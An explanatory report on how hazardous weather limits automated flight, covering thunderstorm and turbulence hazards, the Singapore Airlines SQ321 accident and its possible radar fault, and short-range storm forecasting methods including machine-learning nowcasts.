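# Weather and turbulence prediction as a limit on automated flight

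## Hazardous weather and who decides to avoid it

Weather avoidance means keeping aircraft out of air that could damage them or injure the people inside. The main hazards are thunderstorms, turbulence and ice. Airlines deal with them by combining forecasts, sensors on the aircraft (chiefly radar) and the judgement of the people who plan, fly and direct each flight. An aircraft that flies without a pilot's judgement has only the forecasts and the sensors. How well it can avoid dangerous air with those alone depends on what anyone can know about that air, how far in advance, and with how much certainty.

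### Thunderstorms, turbulence and ice

A thunderstorm consists of one or more convective cells, each a column of warm, moist air that rises until its moisture condenses and falls as rain. According to the *Aviation Weather Handbook* (2026) of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a cell typically lasts about 30 minutes, and its updraft can exceed 3,000 feet per minute (15 metres per second). In a supercell, a long-lived storm built around one rotating updraft, the air may rise three times as fast. Storms with only one cell are rare. Most are clusters or lines in which new cells keep replacing old ones, so a line of storms can stretch for hundreds of miles and last for many hours.

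The worst turbulence inside a storm cloud occurs where rising and sinking air meet, and in a severe storm it can destroy an aircraft. Convectively induced turbulence, the rough air that a storm's currents create in and around it, extends several thousand feet above a severe storm and up to 20 miles to the side.

An aircraft may also meet hail in clear air several miles from a storm, and hailstones more than half an inch across can do significant damage within seconds, according to the FAA's *Thunderstorms* (2013), an advisory circular for pilots. Lightning can puncture an aircraft's skin and damage its radios and navigation equipment, though it very rarely causes a serious accident. A strong updraft can hold up enough rainwater to stall a jet engine, and in 2013 the FAA knew of no sure protection except staying away from the storm.

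The main threat near the ground is the downburst, a mass of air that sinks out of a storm, hits the surface and spreads outwards. A microburst is a small, intense downburst, usually less than 2.5 miles across and lasting 5 to 15 minutes. An aircraft coming in to land through one often meets a headwind first, and the pilot reduces power to compensate. The headwind then becomes a tailwind, and airspeed drops sharply while the aircraft is low and has too little thrust. The crew may have 5 to 15 seconds to recognise this and respond, and some microbursts cannot be escaped by any known technique.

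Clear-air turbulence occurs outside clouds, usually above 15,000 feet, where the wind changes sharply over a short distance beside a jet stream. A typical patch is 100 to 300 miles long, 50 to 100 miles wide and 5,000 feet deep, and lasts from half an hour to a day. An airliner covering eight miles a minute would cross its width in roughly 6 to 12 minutes. Because the patch is so shallow, the crew may be able to leave it by changing altitude, if they know where it ends.

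Icing develops more slowly. Cloud droplets can stay liquid well below freezing, and these supercooled droplets freeze when an aircraft hits them. The ice distorts the wing's shape and keeps building while the aircraft is in the cloud, so the time spent there matters more than how long the cloud lasts. Almost all icing happens between 0 and −20 °C, and about half of icing incidents occur between 5,000 and 13,000 feet. Jets climb through that layer quickly and cruise above it, but propeller aircraft often have to stay in it. Icing conditions can change over distances of a few tens of kilometres or less. The most dangerous ice comes from supercooled large drops, which can run back along the wing and freeze behind the surfaces that the de-icing equipment protects.

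### The accident record

Turbulence injures people on airliners more often than any other hazard. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) lists it as the most common category of airliner accident, averaging 22.6 a year worldwide from 2020 to 2024. The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO (2025), attributed nearly three-quarters of all serious injuries in 2024 to turbulence.

Turbulence also accounts for about 75 percent of weather-related accidents and incidents each year, according to a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) figure cited by the science writer Merket (2026) in *Prepare for takeoff into smoother skies*. That figure must cover only airlines. In Aviation Week's *Tackling Turbulence*, an NTSB meteorologist put the share at 71 percent for US air carriers between 2000 and 2011. The share is far smaller across all US aviation, where most accidents involve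 private flying. The FAA's *Wake & Weather Turbulence Report* (2016) lists 2,983 weather-related accidents from 2002 to 2013, of which 182, or 6 percent, involved turbulence. Of those 182, 38 were fatal, none of them in scheduled airline service.

The NTSB's *Preventing Turbulence-Related Injuries in Air Carrier Operations* (2021) is the fullest account of turbulence accidents on airliners. Turbulence played a part in 111 of the 295 accidents that US airlines had from 2009 to 2018. Convection caused the turbulence in 58 percent of those 111 accidents, and another 29 percent involved clear-air turbulence. The rate of turbulence accidents per flight hour had shown no clear trend since 1989, but their share of all accidents grew because airlines were having fewer accidents of other kinds.

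An event counts as an accident if it kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft, and all 111 qualified through injury alone. Of the 123 people with serious injuries, 97 were flight attendants, and the records show only one with a seat belt fastened. Pilots grade turbulence as light, moderate, severe or extreme by how their own aircraft behaves. Meteorologists prefer the eddy dissipation rate, which measures the air itself. In 41 percent of the accidents, the crew graded the turbulence only as moderate.

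These numbers apply poorly to uncrewed aircraft, which have no pilot on board and may be steered remotely by a person, supervised by one or left to fly themselves. A freight drone carries no flight attendants who could be injured, so the concerns are whether the aircraft survives and, if it doesn't, where it comes down. The airline record contains little information about either.

### Going around, not through

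The FAA describes airborne weather radar as a tool "for avoiding severe weather—not for penetrating it", so it advises pilots to stay at least 20 miles from any thunderstorm that is severe or returns an intense radar echo, and to fly between two such storms only if they are at least 40 miles apart. Pilots may pass closer to weaker echoes. If storms cover more than half of an area, pilots should go around all of it or, if they cannot, land and wait. They should not fly under a storm or its anvil, the flat top that spreads out downwind. They should treat any storm that reaches 35,000 feet as extremely hazardous.

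They should also not fly between cells using datalink weather, the radar pictures that ground stations make and send to the aircraft. These pictures can be older than the displayed age by 15 to 20 minutes, at least half the life of a typical cell.

None of this is binding. Controllers who handle traffic around airports told the NTSB that they often could not give aircraft the full 20 miles and still keep traffic moving.

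The FAA advises crews caught in a storm to hold the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and bank) constant, let altitude and speed vary, and fly straight on, because turning back adds stress to the aircraft and usually prolongs the encounter. It also advises switching off the autopilot modes that hold altitude and speed, since their corrections strain the structure. An automated system could choose the right setting too. Autopilots already keep aircraft steady in ordinary rough air. Some aircraft also have gust suppression systems, which sense a gust at the nose about a tenth of a second before it reaches the wing, far too little time for a human pilot to react. The main open problem for automated flight is deciding where to fly.

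### Who decides on an airline flight

At a US airline, the first decision about avoiding hazardous weather falls to the dispatcher, a licensed specialist who plans the route and fuel before departure and shares responsibility for the flight with the captain. The NTSB interviewed staff at ten airlines and found that dispatchers relied mainly on commercial weather software, because the National Weather Service's own advisories were of limited use to them. Airlines must use weather sources that the FAA has approved for them, according to *Chapter 7. Safety of Flight* in the agency's manual for pilots. All ten airlines in the NTSB study prohibited dispatchers from sending a flight into forecast severe turbulence. Few had a rule for light or moderate turbulence, which left those cases to the dispatcher's judgement.

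The captain receives the plan in the dispatch release, which the captain and the dispatcher both sign. They rarely discuss it. The captain studies the weather on a tablet and tells the cabin crew where to expect turbulence.

After takeoff, the pilots make most of the decisions. They have the radar, the view from the window, radio reports from aircraft ahead, and text messages from the dispatcher, who must keep them informed of weather that could affect safety. Pilots at most large airlines could also refresh the weather on their tablets during the flight, but those at most regional airlines could not. They use this information to decide which side of a storm to pass, whether to change altitude or slow down, and when to switch on the seat-belt sign.

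A controller, whose main task is to keep aircraft apart, must approve any detour. Weather Service meteorologists work in the centres that handle cruising traffic and write advisories for controllers. But controllers told the NTSB that they mostly react to turbulence. They learn of it from pilots, and they need another aircraft to fly through the same place to find out whether it is still there. Some wanted a forecast good enough to steer traffic around rough air in advance, while others thought turbulence was too unpredictable for that ever to work.

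Much information is lost between pilots, controllers, dispatchers and meteorologists. Pilots tell controllers how rough the ride is but seldom file a formal report. Dispatchers tend to enter the reports they receive into their own company's software, where other airlines cannot see them. Weather Service meteorologists said they issue most warnings of severe turbulence only after a pilot has reported encountering it.

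Sharing more information would help, but perhaps less than expected. In 59 of the 111 accidents, the crew already knew there was a risk of turbulence, though the NTSB counted even a mention in a briefing as knowing. A crew that expects turbulence somewhere on the descent still doesn't know in which minute everyone needs to be strapped in.

### Taking the pilot out

Automation can take over these decisions by degrees. In automated flight under a pilot, as on today's airliners, the autopilot follows a route that a person on board chooses and changes. In remotely supervised flight, that person sits on the ground and knows the aircraft's situation only through a data link. In fully autonomous flight, the machine alone chooses the route.

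In slides for UCAR's *UAS Weather Forum* (2022), Matthias Steiner of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research described how removing the pilot from an aircraft makes weather harder to handle. The aircraft loses an "onboard detector of environmental clues". A supervisor on the ground may not immediately understand what the aircraft is going through while wind pushes it off its path or drains its battery faster than planned. Moisture and ice can distort readings from the sensors meant to replace the pilot's eyes. Steiner also warned that the link to the ground will fail at some point. The aircraft then has to make its own decisions with the data and software it has on board, whether or not its designers intended that.

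Having no pilot on board to look outside matters more for some hazards than for others. A pilot can see a ring of blowing dust, which is sometimes the only visible sign of a microburst, or a shelf of cloud along the front of a storm, which marks the top of a zone of extreme turbulence. But the FAA warns pilots not to judge the turbulence inside a storm by its appearance, and clear-air turbulence frequently gives no visual clue. In these cases, a person on board has little advantage over a machine with the same data.

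### Forecasts and their errors

A weather observation is a raw measurement, such as a radar echo. A forecast is a prediction that meteorologists base on observations and mathematical models. A nowcast is an estimate of the weather from now up to a few hours ahead, based mainly on fresh observations. Dispatchers plan routes with forecasts, and crews can use nowcasts to change those routes in flight.

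Lead time is the time between issuing a forecast or warning and the moment it applies to. A forecast issued at noon for two o'clock has a lead time of two hours. If a storm cell lasts 30 minutes, the cell that will block the aircraft's path at two o'clock does not exist at noon. Two hours ahead, a forecaster can say that storms are likely in a region but can hardly say where the gaps between them will be.

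Meteorologists can give a probability of hazardous weather instead of a plain yes or no. They often use an ensemble forecast, in which they run a model many times from slightly different starting states and look at how far the results spread. If 6 runs out of 20 put a storm on the route, the raw estimate is 30 percent. That estimate is reliable only if, across many forecasts of 30 percent, storms occur about 30 percent of the time.

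The detection rate of a yes-or-no warning is the share of real hazards it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly marks as hazardous. Neither rate is the chance that a given warning is right. When a hazard is rare, most warnings can be false even if the forecast is fairly good. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 stretches of air, 20 contain severe turbulence. A forecast with a detection rate of 75 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent catches 15 of those 20, but also marks 98 of the 980 harmless stretches. Only 15 of its 113 warnings, or about one in eight, are right.

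Anyone using a probability forecast to avoid hazardous weather has to choose how high the probability must be before the aircraft turns away. A lower threshold avoids more real hazards but also causes more unnecessary detours, which use extra fuel and time. Captains and dispatchers can make this choice on each flight, often without using a number, but for an aircraft that avoids weather without human input, someone has to set a numerical threshold before takeoff.

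## Singapore Airlines flight SQ321 and the storm its radar did not show

On 21 May 2024, Singapore Airlines flight SQ321, a Boeing 777 flying from London to Singapore, hit severe turbulence over south-west Myanmar. One passenger died and 79 other people were injured. The pilots said that their weather radar had shown nothing and that they had seen no cloud in their path. Satellite images show that a cloud there had grown to their altitude in the previous few minutes. The main account is *B777-300ER, 9V-SWM Turbulence Event over Myanmar* (2026), the final report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, which could not determine whether the radar had failed.

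### The forecasts before departure

The route weather map in the crew's London briefing package showed no significant weather between Bulgaria and the Bay of Bengal and no clear-air turbulence over Myanmar. From the south of Myanmar to Singapore, it forecast "occasional" cumulonimbus, meaning thunderclouds over at most 50 to 75 percent of the marked area. Thunderclouds form in that region every day, so the map added little to what the pilots already expected, and it did not show where in that area the clouds would be.

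A more detailed forecast came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose ensemble consists of 51 runs of a global model with a grid spacing of about 9 km. Gisinger, Bramberger and colleagues (2024) examined it in *Severe Convectively Induced Turbulence Hitting a Passenger Aircraft*. The latest forecast available before departure started from atmospheric conditions at 00:00 UTC on 20 May, nearly 32 hours before the accident. It gave a 12 percent chance that the eddy dissipation rate at the accident location would exceed 0.18, the level at which a light aircraft experiences moderate turbulence. For a heavy aircraft such as a 777, that level is about 0.27.

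The runs put their storms in slightly different places. When the researchers also counted runs with such turbulence up to 0.2 degrees (about 22 km) away, the probability rose to 36 percent. When they left convection out of the turbulence calculation, the predicted rate dropped to about 0.05, so nearly all the predicted turbulence came from storms. The next day's forecast was sharper, with probabilities of 30 to 40 percent in places. But the centre takes about nine hours to compute and release a forecast, so this one came out an hour after the accident.

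Gisinger and colleagues argue that airlines should take even a 5 or 10 percent chance of severe turbulence seriously, and that this forecast could have led the crew to switch on the seat-belt sign and postpone the meal service. That is reasonable for such easy precautions. The forecast would have been far less useful for choosing a route, because it gave probabilities of 10 to 20 percent wherever it predicted storms over land, while the updraft that hit the aircraft was only about 9.5 km wide, roughly one square of the model's grid. An automated aircraft with its threshold set at 10 percent would have had to avoid much of southern Myanmar, while one set at 20 percent would have flown the same route as SQ321.

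### The encounter

At 07:30 the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, about 165 nautical miles short of the accident location. The captain and a second captain were at the controls. Their displays were set to a range of 320 nautical miles and showed no weather. The captain saw thin, high cloud in the distance, and the second captain saw none.

At 07:44:52 the pilots asked the controller for a more direct route because of weather. They later told investigators that the weather had not worried them and that they had mentioned it to make approval more likely. Over the next few minutes the second pilot changed the range of the right-hand display several times, finally to 40 nautical miles. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no conversation about weather.

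The turbulence began at 07:49:23. The aircraft sped up to Mach 0.88, just below its limit of 0.89, and the second pilot deployed the speed brakes. The captain selected a lower speed, switched on the seat-belt sign and called out "Seat belt on", but had no time to make an announcement to the cabin.

The aircraft was also rising. The autopilot, set to hold 37,000 feet, lowered the nose until it pointed 5 degrees below the horizon. Singapore Airlines found in a simulator that an aircraft in still air would then descend at 6,000 to 7,000 feet per minute, but SQ321 was climbing at more than 2,000. The airline concluded that the surrounding air was rising at 8,000 to 9,000 feet per minute. The aircraft's manufacturer calculated a maximum of 9,000 (about 46 metres per second), a speed that rising air reaches in a supercell.

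About 18 seconds after the first bumps, the vertical acceleration dropped from +1.35 G to −1.5 G in 0.6 seconds. At +1 G people feel their normal weight, and below zero anyone without a seat belt rises towards the ceiling. Within another four seconds the acceleration rose to +1.5 G, and those people fell. The pilots disengaged the autopilot when they moved the controls to steady the aircraft, and they flew by hand for 21 seconds before switching it back on at 07:50:05.

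The flight data suggest that the autopilot's altitude-hold mode, which the FAA advises pilots to switch off in a storm, may have made this encounter worse, though the investigators did not examine this. An updraft adds lift, and the autopilot lowers the nose to offset the climb. If the updraft then ends suddenly, the wing has too little lift. The data show that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air decreased rapidly as the acceleration went negative.

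The investigators recorded these injuries:

| People on board | Died | Serious injuries | Minor injuries | Unhurt | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Passengers | 1 | 51 | 22 | 137 | 211 |
| Cabin crew | 0 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| Pilots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Everyone | 1 | 56 | 23 | 149 | 229 |

Most of the injuries were to the head, neck and spine. The death certificate of the passenger who died lists heart failure and fluid in the lungs as the cause. The crew diverted to Bangkok and landed at 08:45.

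### A cloud that grew in ten minutes

Two groups of clouds matter to the case. The larger one was producing rain about 50 nautical miles inland from the west coast, and its tops stayed between 45,000 and 52,000 feet. The smaller one was at the accident location and was growing quickly. According to Singapore's weather service, its top rose from about 27,500 feet at 07:40 to about 40,000 feet at 07:50.

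That is an average of 1,250 feet per minute. If the cloud grew at a steady rate, the time it took to reach the aircraft's cruising level was

(37,000 − 27,500) ÷ 1,250 = 7.6 minutes.

The storm's top therefore passed 37,000 feet at about 07:47:36, 1 minute 47 seconds before the turbulence began. The aircraft had a ground speed of 257 metres per second, so it was then about 27 km away, already closer than the 20 miles the FAA recommends keeping from a severe storm.

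The cloud became a threat somewhat earlier, because turbulence extends above a storm's top. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *A350-900, Registration 9V-SMB Turbulence Event* (2026) quotes an instruction in Singapore Airlines' manual for another aircraft type to clear the dangerous part of a convective cloud by 5,000 feet. If the cloud rose at the same steady rate, its top came within 5,000 feet of SQ321's altitude just under six minutes before the encounter. At 07:40 the aircraft was nearly 80 nautical miles away and the cloud top was 9,500 feet below its path, so a pilot who knew about the cloud could reasonably have planned to fly over it.

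These times are estimates based on only two heights. If the cloud grew slowly at first and then faster, the warning was shorter. Satellite images would not have helped much. CIMSS's *Singapore Airlines Flight SQ321 encounters severe turbulence* shows that the Japanese satellite Himawari-9 produced one every ten minutes. The 07:40 image was more than nine minutes old when the turbulence began, and the next one came too late. A ground station would have had to predict the growth from earlier images, and forecasters can seldom tell which young clouds will grow like this.

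### What airborne radar can detect

An aircraft's weather radar sends microwave pulses from an antenna in the nose and picks up the echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to the rain, and its strength indicates how heavy the rain is, which the display shows in green, yellow or red. The radar on SQ321 could detect rain heavier than 0.7 mm per hour up to 320 nautical miles ahead and 80 degrees to either side. The aircraft would take about 38 minutes to fly 320 nautical miles, which is longer than a typical convective cell lasts.

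Raindrops reflect microwaves well, but ice crystals reflect them weakly, and clear air returns almost nothing. The radar display therefore mainly shows rain, and pilots have to infer from it where the air is rough. This works less well at cruising altitude, where a storm consists mostly of ice, and for a young cloud, which can have a strong updraft before it contains much rain. The investigators had no rainfall measurement for the cloud that SQ321 met, so even a radar that was working perfectly might have shown little of it.

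The radar beam is narrow and must point at the right height. The pilot tilts it by hand on older sets. Newer sets scan at many angles and combine the results. Honeywell Aerospace's *IntuVue RDR-4000 3D Weather Radar System* describes a model that uses 17 angles to cover everything from the ground to 60,000 feet.

The two pilots on SQ321 were using different radar display settings. The second pilot's display was in automatic mode, as the radar's manufacturer recommends. At that altitude, automatic mode prominently shows any weather within 4,000 feet above or below the aircraft, and convective weather down to 25,000 feet. The captain's display was in manual mode, which shows only the weather at one selected altitude, here 33,000 feet. If the cloud grew at the steady rate used above, it reached 33,000 feet about five minutes before the encounter. Before then it could not have appeared on the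 captain's display, even if the radar was working perfectly.

The captain had also turned the gain, which controls the radar's sensitivity, to its maximum. "I was on MAX I don't see anything here", the captain said three minutes after the drop. Higher gain makes a weak echo look stronger, so green may become yellow or red, but it doesn't reveal a cloud that returns no echo.

Heavy rain causes another problem, called attenuation. The rain absorbs and scatters so much of the radar beam that little of it reaches whatever lies behind. A second storm may then be missing from the display, and what looks like a thin band of rain may be the front edge of a large storm.

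Many radars can also detect turbulence, by measuring how much the speeds of neighbouring raindrops differ. This needs rain too, and works over a shorter distance. AINonline's *Honeywell Obtains EASA Nod for RDR-7000 Weather Radar* (2021) gives the ranges of one radar for business jets and helicopters as 320 nautical miles for weather, 60 for turbulence and 5 for windshear, a sudden change in the wind. At SQ321's speed, an aircraft covers 60 nautical miles in about seven minutes.

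Lidar works like radar but uses laser light, which scatters off dust and other fine particles. It can therefore measure air movement where there is no rain, including some clear-air turbulence that radar cannot detect. Its warning is short, because at SQ321's speed each 10 km of range gives 39 seconds. That is enough time for people to sit down and fasten their belts, but not for the aircraft to detour around a storm. Thick cloud blocks the light. A single forward beam measures only air moving towards or away from the aircraft, so it responds weakly to an updraft straight ahead. Lidar might have detected disturbed air around the cloud that SQ321 met, if the air between the aircraft and the disturbance was clear.

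### Did the radar fail?

The main reason to suspect SQ321's radar is that the larger group of clouds was within its range and all the rain there was heavy enough for it to detect. A ground radar at Yangon showed rain of between 1 and 100 mm per hour in those clouds at 07:42. Four other aircraft in Myanmar's airspace, all with a different model of radar, had weather on their displays and changed course to avoid it. None of the four flew at 37,000 feet or over the accident location, so their crews could confirm the storms in the region but not the small cloud.

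No device recorded what SQ321's displays showed. The investigators believed the pilots' account that the displays had shown no weather, partly because the second pilot had changed the display range repeatedly and neither pilot had mentioned weather, and partly because the captain sounded surprised afterwards. The crew said that weather first appeared on the displays during the diversion, below 31,000 feet. The captain had just changed the left display to automatic mode and normal gain, but the right display had been on those settings before the accident, so the left display's earlier settings cannot explain why both had been empty.

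The maintenance records also suggest a radar fault. Singapore Airlines' 777s made about 29,000 flights between May 2023 and July 2025. Crews reported that the display showed less weather than was there (under-painting) on 12 of these flights and none of it (no-painting) on 20. The radar gives no fault message in either case.

Three of those 32 reports concerned the right-hand radar on this aircraft, the one in use on SQ321. Crews reported under-painting on 29 April and 1 May 2024. On 15 May, six days before the accident, another crew could see storm clouds through the window while the display was empty. When they switched to the left-hand radar, the weather appeared on the display.

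After each report, engineers ran the test in the maintenance manual and the radar passed. The test uses an artificial pattern and simulated alerts, without sending out the normal beam, so it cannot reproduce conditions in flight. The airline investigated a defect further only if it occurred three times within ten days, and these three reports were spread over 16 days.

Another crew compared the two radars while flying the aircraft home from Bangkok. The right-hand one showed less weather, but the radar's manufacturer rejected the result because the crew had taken their photographs one minute after switching radars, and the system needs five minutes to build a complete picture. The crew said the display had not changed after five minutes, but they had not taken a second photograph.

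The manufacturer also tested the radar's parts and found no fault it thought relevant to the flight. The radar's memory held no fault codes from the flight. The manufacturer knew that defective diodes in other batches had caused under-painting without a warning, but it found none in this radar.

Some of the radar tests nevertheless gave odd results. In a comparison on the ground, a reference radar showed a green echo from one mountain where both of the aircraft's radars showed nothing, and the aircraft's radars showed another mountain too strongly. The manufacturer replied that a difference of as little as 1 decibel, or about a quarter in echo power, can separate green from a black screen, and that this was within tolerance. In another test, a gain control in its normal position gave a reading of −7 decibels instead of zero, which would cut the echo to a fifth. The antenna also scanned erratically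 in extreme cold. The investigators doubted that the gain or antenna problem had occurred on SQ321, because the crew saw neither the label that appears when gain is altered nor an antenna warning.

In their analysis, the investigators call no-painting, where the radar fails to display weather that is present, "likely", but they conclude only that they cannot rule it out. The report of 15 May and the heavy rain within range make a fault the better explanation for an empty display. But the evidence that the display was empty comes from the crew, who also missed widespread cloud that other pilots saw. A fault would also not fully explain the accident. A working radar would probably have shown the larger storms and put the crew on guard, but it might still have missed the small cloud.

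### Checking an empty display

Other radars have also failed to show weather, with no obvious warning. In December 2025 a staff safety committee at Air France warned that radar images on the airline's Airbus A350s could be inaccurate beyond 80 nautical miles, according to Air Data News' *Air France pilots raise concerns over Honeywell radar on Airbus A350*. Airbus said the problem posed no critical safety risk. *Weather detection on Honeywell RDR-7000 system*, by ud Din, describes weather missing from the display at about 50 to 120 nautical miles on some Bombardier business jets.

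A radar fault is much easier to handle when the radar reports it. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HTYO operated by Air France* describes a 2023 flight from Osaka on which radar fault messages appeared during the climb and the crew turned back. Software could also turn back in response to such messages. But when a radar fails without a fault message, its output is the same as in clear air, so the software has nothing to react to.

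The investigators define no-painting as an empty radar display when weather is visible from the cockpit, so a case is recorded only if a pilot looks outside and notices the difference. The 32 Singapore Airlines reports amount to about one flight in 900, but the true rate may be higher because pilots often cannot make the comparison at night or in cloud. A fleet without pilots would produce no such reports unless it had another way to check the display.

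An empty radar display is usually correct, which makes the rare failure hard to spot. Suppose that half of all flights have storms within range, and that on one in 900 of those flights the radar shows no storms and gives no warning that it has failed. Out of 1,800 flights, 901 would have an empty display, 900 because there were no storms and one because the radar had failed. Software with no other information would be right to rely on the radar. It would no longer be right to do so if it also had a recent ground radar image showing heavy rain within range.

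An aircraft could make several such checks:

- It could compare two radars. This exposed the fault on 15 May, but the 777's two systems share one antenna and only one operates at a time, so a fault in the antenna would affect both.
- It could look for the ground. Coasts and mountains are always there, so a radar that fails to show them is suspect. The crew flying home from Bangkok used this method.
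- It could compare its radar with datalink weather. An old image is a poor guide to the gaps between storms, but it can still reveal that a large area of rain is missing from the display.

These might not have revealed the small cloud, but they could have indicated that an empty display did not guarantee clear air.

Pilots can look outside as another independent check on the radar, and the investigators advise crews to compare the view with the display whenever possible. The SQ321 crew did not see the widespread clouds, and the investigators wrote that they could not understand why. Pilots at cruising altitude mostly watch their instruments and look out only occasionally, so having a pilot on board does not guarantee that someone will check the display against the view outside.

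The investigators also asked for aircraft to record what their radar displays show. International rules require this only on heavy aircraft of types certified since the start of 2023. An automated aircraft could store the radar data its software uses, which would make it easier to find a fault afterwards if it had given no warning.

### Two encounters in June 2025

Singapore's investigators published reports in June 2026 on two other turbulence accidents, neither of which involved a known radar fault.

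On 27 June 2025 an Airbus A350 was descending towards Shanghai when its crew saw, on radar and through the window, two storms with a clear gap of about 20 nautical miles between them. They chose to fly through the gap, which would keep them no more than 10 nautical miles from the nearer storm, half the distance their manual recommends. They then entered a layer of cloud, where they could track the storms only by radar. When they came out, the storm on the left was much closer than they had expected. The crew asked to turn away, and the captain began the turn before the controller had approved it, but the aircraft hit turbulence about five seconds after the request. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau suggested that attenuation might have hidden part of the storm from the radar.

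The other flight, on 9 June, was a Scoot Boeing 787 cruising in cloud at 39,000 feet. According to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *B787-8 Registration 9V-OFI Turbulence Event* (2026), the first officer noticed a green echo, which indicates light rain, 8 to 10 nautical miles ahead, or about one minute away. It appeared on a small display with a fixed short range but not on the main one, which was set to a longer range. The crew wanted to turn right, but the radio was too busy for them to ask. The captain thought the aircraft could pass through the echo and switched on the seat-belt sign as a precaution. The turbulence began before the captain could tell the cabin crew to sit down. Another aircraft had flown the same route at the same altitude half an hour earlier without deviating.

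A machine could have avoided some of these difficulties by monitoring every display range at once and always keeping a minimum distance from storms. It would still have had to decide whether a weak green echo justified a detour, and needed either the controller's approval or permission to turn without it. Scoot has since reminded its pilots that, under special procedures, they may leave their route without clearance to avoid weather.

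On both flights, the seat-belt sign was on before the turbulence began. None of the 484 passengers was hurt, and the eight people injured were all cabin crew. The A350's acceleration peaked at +2.63 G, higher than the peak recorded on SQ321, but it barely went below zero, and negative acceleration is what throws people out of their seats. Neither aircraft was damaged, and the damage listed for SQ321 was all inside the cabin.

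## Forecasting thunderstorms minutes to hours ahead

Forecasters can predict where thunderstorms will be over the next few hours by projecting the latest radar picture forward, running a physical model of the atmosphere from fresh observations, or running a machine-learning model trained on past weather. All three methods predict large, established storms much better than small ones that have yet to form, such as the cloud that grew into the path of SQ321. Machine learning has recently made forecasts for the first two hours much more accurate, but its advantage almost disappears by three hours.

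### The models the United States runs

The main US storm model of the past decade is the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), which the National Weather Service has run since 2014 and restarts every hour with new observations. It divides the country into squares 3 km wide, which are small enough to simulate the larger storms directly. The European model whose forecast covered SQ321's route uses squares 9 km wide, so it has to estimate the combined effect of the storms inside each one.

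On 3 November 2026 the Weather Service put a newer model into operation, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS). According to NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, the RRFS restarts every hour and has 3 km squares, like the HRRR, but it covers all of North America and comes with an ensemble. The HRRR is still operational. According to the National Weather Service's *Webinar Notes* (2026), the agency plans to retire it only when a later version of the RRFS brings a new method of solving the equations of air motion. The agency has not set a date.

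It is not yet clear whether the RRFS or the HRRR predicts storms better. The Weather Service said the RRFS may predict too much heavy rain, but its forecasters judged the two models about equal on three derechos (long-lived windstorms from lines of thunderstorms) in June 2026. The agency's webinar notes included no statistics comparing the models, so the HRRR's published scores may not apply to the RRFS.

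### Moving the radar picture forward

The simplest method needs only the last few radar images. Software compares them to work out how each patch of echo has moved, then shifts the newest image along the same paths for the length of the forecast, without changing the strength of the echoes. In *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used this method as a baseline for a new AI model, starting from four images that spanned 30 minutes.

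A more elaborate version, STEPS, separates the image into patterns of different sizes. Small patterns become unpredictable first, so STEPS gradually replaces them with random ones. Repeating the process with different random patterns gives an ensemble of forecasts.

An error of 2 metres per second in a storm's estimated speed does limited harm at first, putting the forecast position off by 3.6 km after 30 minutes, but the gap grows to 14 km after two hours. The larger problem is that cells can form or die within 15 minutes. A shifted radar image contains only the cells that were there at the start, and STEPS adds random rain only near existing echoes.

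### Running a physical model

A physical model starts from an earlier forecast, which software adjusts towards the latest measurements in a process called data assimilation. The model then calculates how wind, temperature and moisture will change, in steps of a few seconds. Unlike a forecast made by shifting a radar image, it can predict new storms where moist, unstable air starts to rise.

A weather model's thunderstorm forecast depends on quantities that instruments measure poorly, especially moisture in the air. A storm also contains too many kinds of raindrop, hailstone and ice crystal to measure or simulate individually, so the model reduces them to a few averages. Even when the starting state includes a storm, the model usually needs tens of minutes to develop realistic air currents inside it.

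A model with a 3 km grid also can't resolve details as small as 3 km. Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, put the HRRR's effective resolution at about seven grid squares, or 21 km. The updraft that hit SQ321 was less than half that width.

NOAA's National Severe Storms Laboratory designed the Warn-on-Forecast System to predict individual storms over the next few hours. Forecasters now issue most storm warnings after a spotter or radar has detected the danger. NOAA's *Warn-on-Forecast Project* points out that this limits how early they can warn. Warn-on-Forecast would let them issue warnings based on a prediction.

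*Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance from the Warn-on-Forecast System* (2026) describes the design of the Warn-on-Forecast System. An ensemble of 36 model versions takes in radar and satellite data every 15 minutes. Every half hour, 18 of them produce a forecast for the next three or six hours. This takes so much computing that the system covers only an area of 900 by 900 km, which staff move to wherever they expect storms. Assimilating the data and producing a forecast takes more than 15 minutes.

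The system can warn of a large storm well in advance. On 14 March 2025 it predicted a strong chance of a long-lasting tornado in Carter County, Missouri, and forecasters alerted emergency officials more than two hours before the tornado touched down, according to the University of Oklahoma (2025). The university picked this one success to promote the system, and an aircraft needs a much more precise location than a county's emergency officials do.

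Aviation forecasters tried Warn-on-Forecast in the summer of 2024. *The Warn-on-Forecast System Demonstration at the Aviation Weather Center* (2026) reports that the laboratory ran it over two areas near major airports on 19 days. Forecasters found uses for it in their routine work on thunderstorms, but its forecasts did not arrive when the centre needed them. The meteorologists who advise air traffic controllers had trouble even giving feedback because they were so short of staff. The system is still not a routine service, and the Weather Service runs it on demand in a two-year trial, according to *NWS Launches Warn-on-Forecast System Demonstration Project* by Kain, Burke and colleagues.

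### Generating many possible futures

A machine-learning model forecasts from patterns in past weather instead of the equations of air motion. Training it to minimize average error produces blurred forecasts. If a storm is equally likely to end up in either of two places, the forecast with the smallest average squared error shows a half-strength storm in both, which will not happen.

Generative models avoid this by producing one sharp, plausible future at a time. StormScope, which Pathak and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA and the National Severe Storms Laboratory developed, works as follows:

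1. It takes in the past hour of radar, satellite and lightning observations over the United States, as six sets ten minutes apart.
2. It starts with an image of random noise and removes the noise in up to 100 small steps, guided by the observations, until a picture of the weather ten minutes later remains.
3. It adds that picture to its input, drops the oldest set, and repeats the process for the next ten minutes.

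Changing the noise changes the forecast, so 16 runs with different noise give a 16-member ensemble. One two-hour forecast for the whole country takes about five and a half minutes on two processors.

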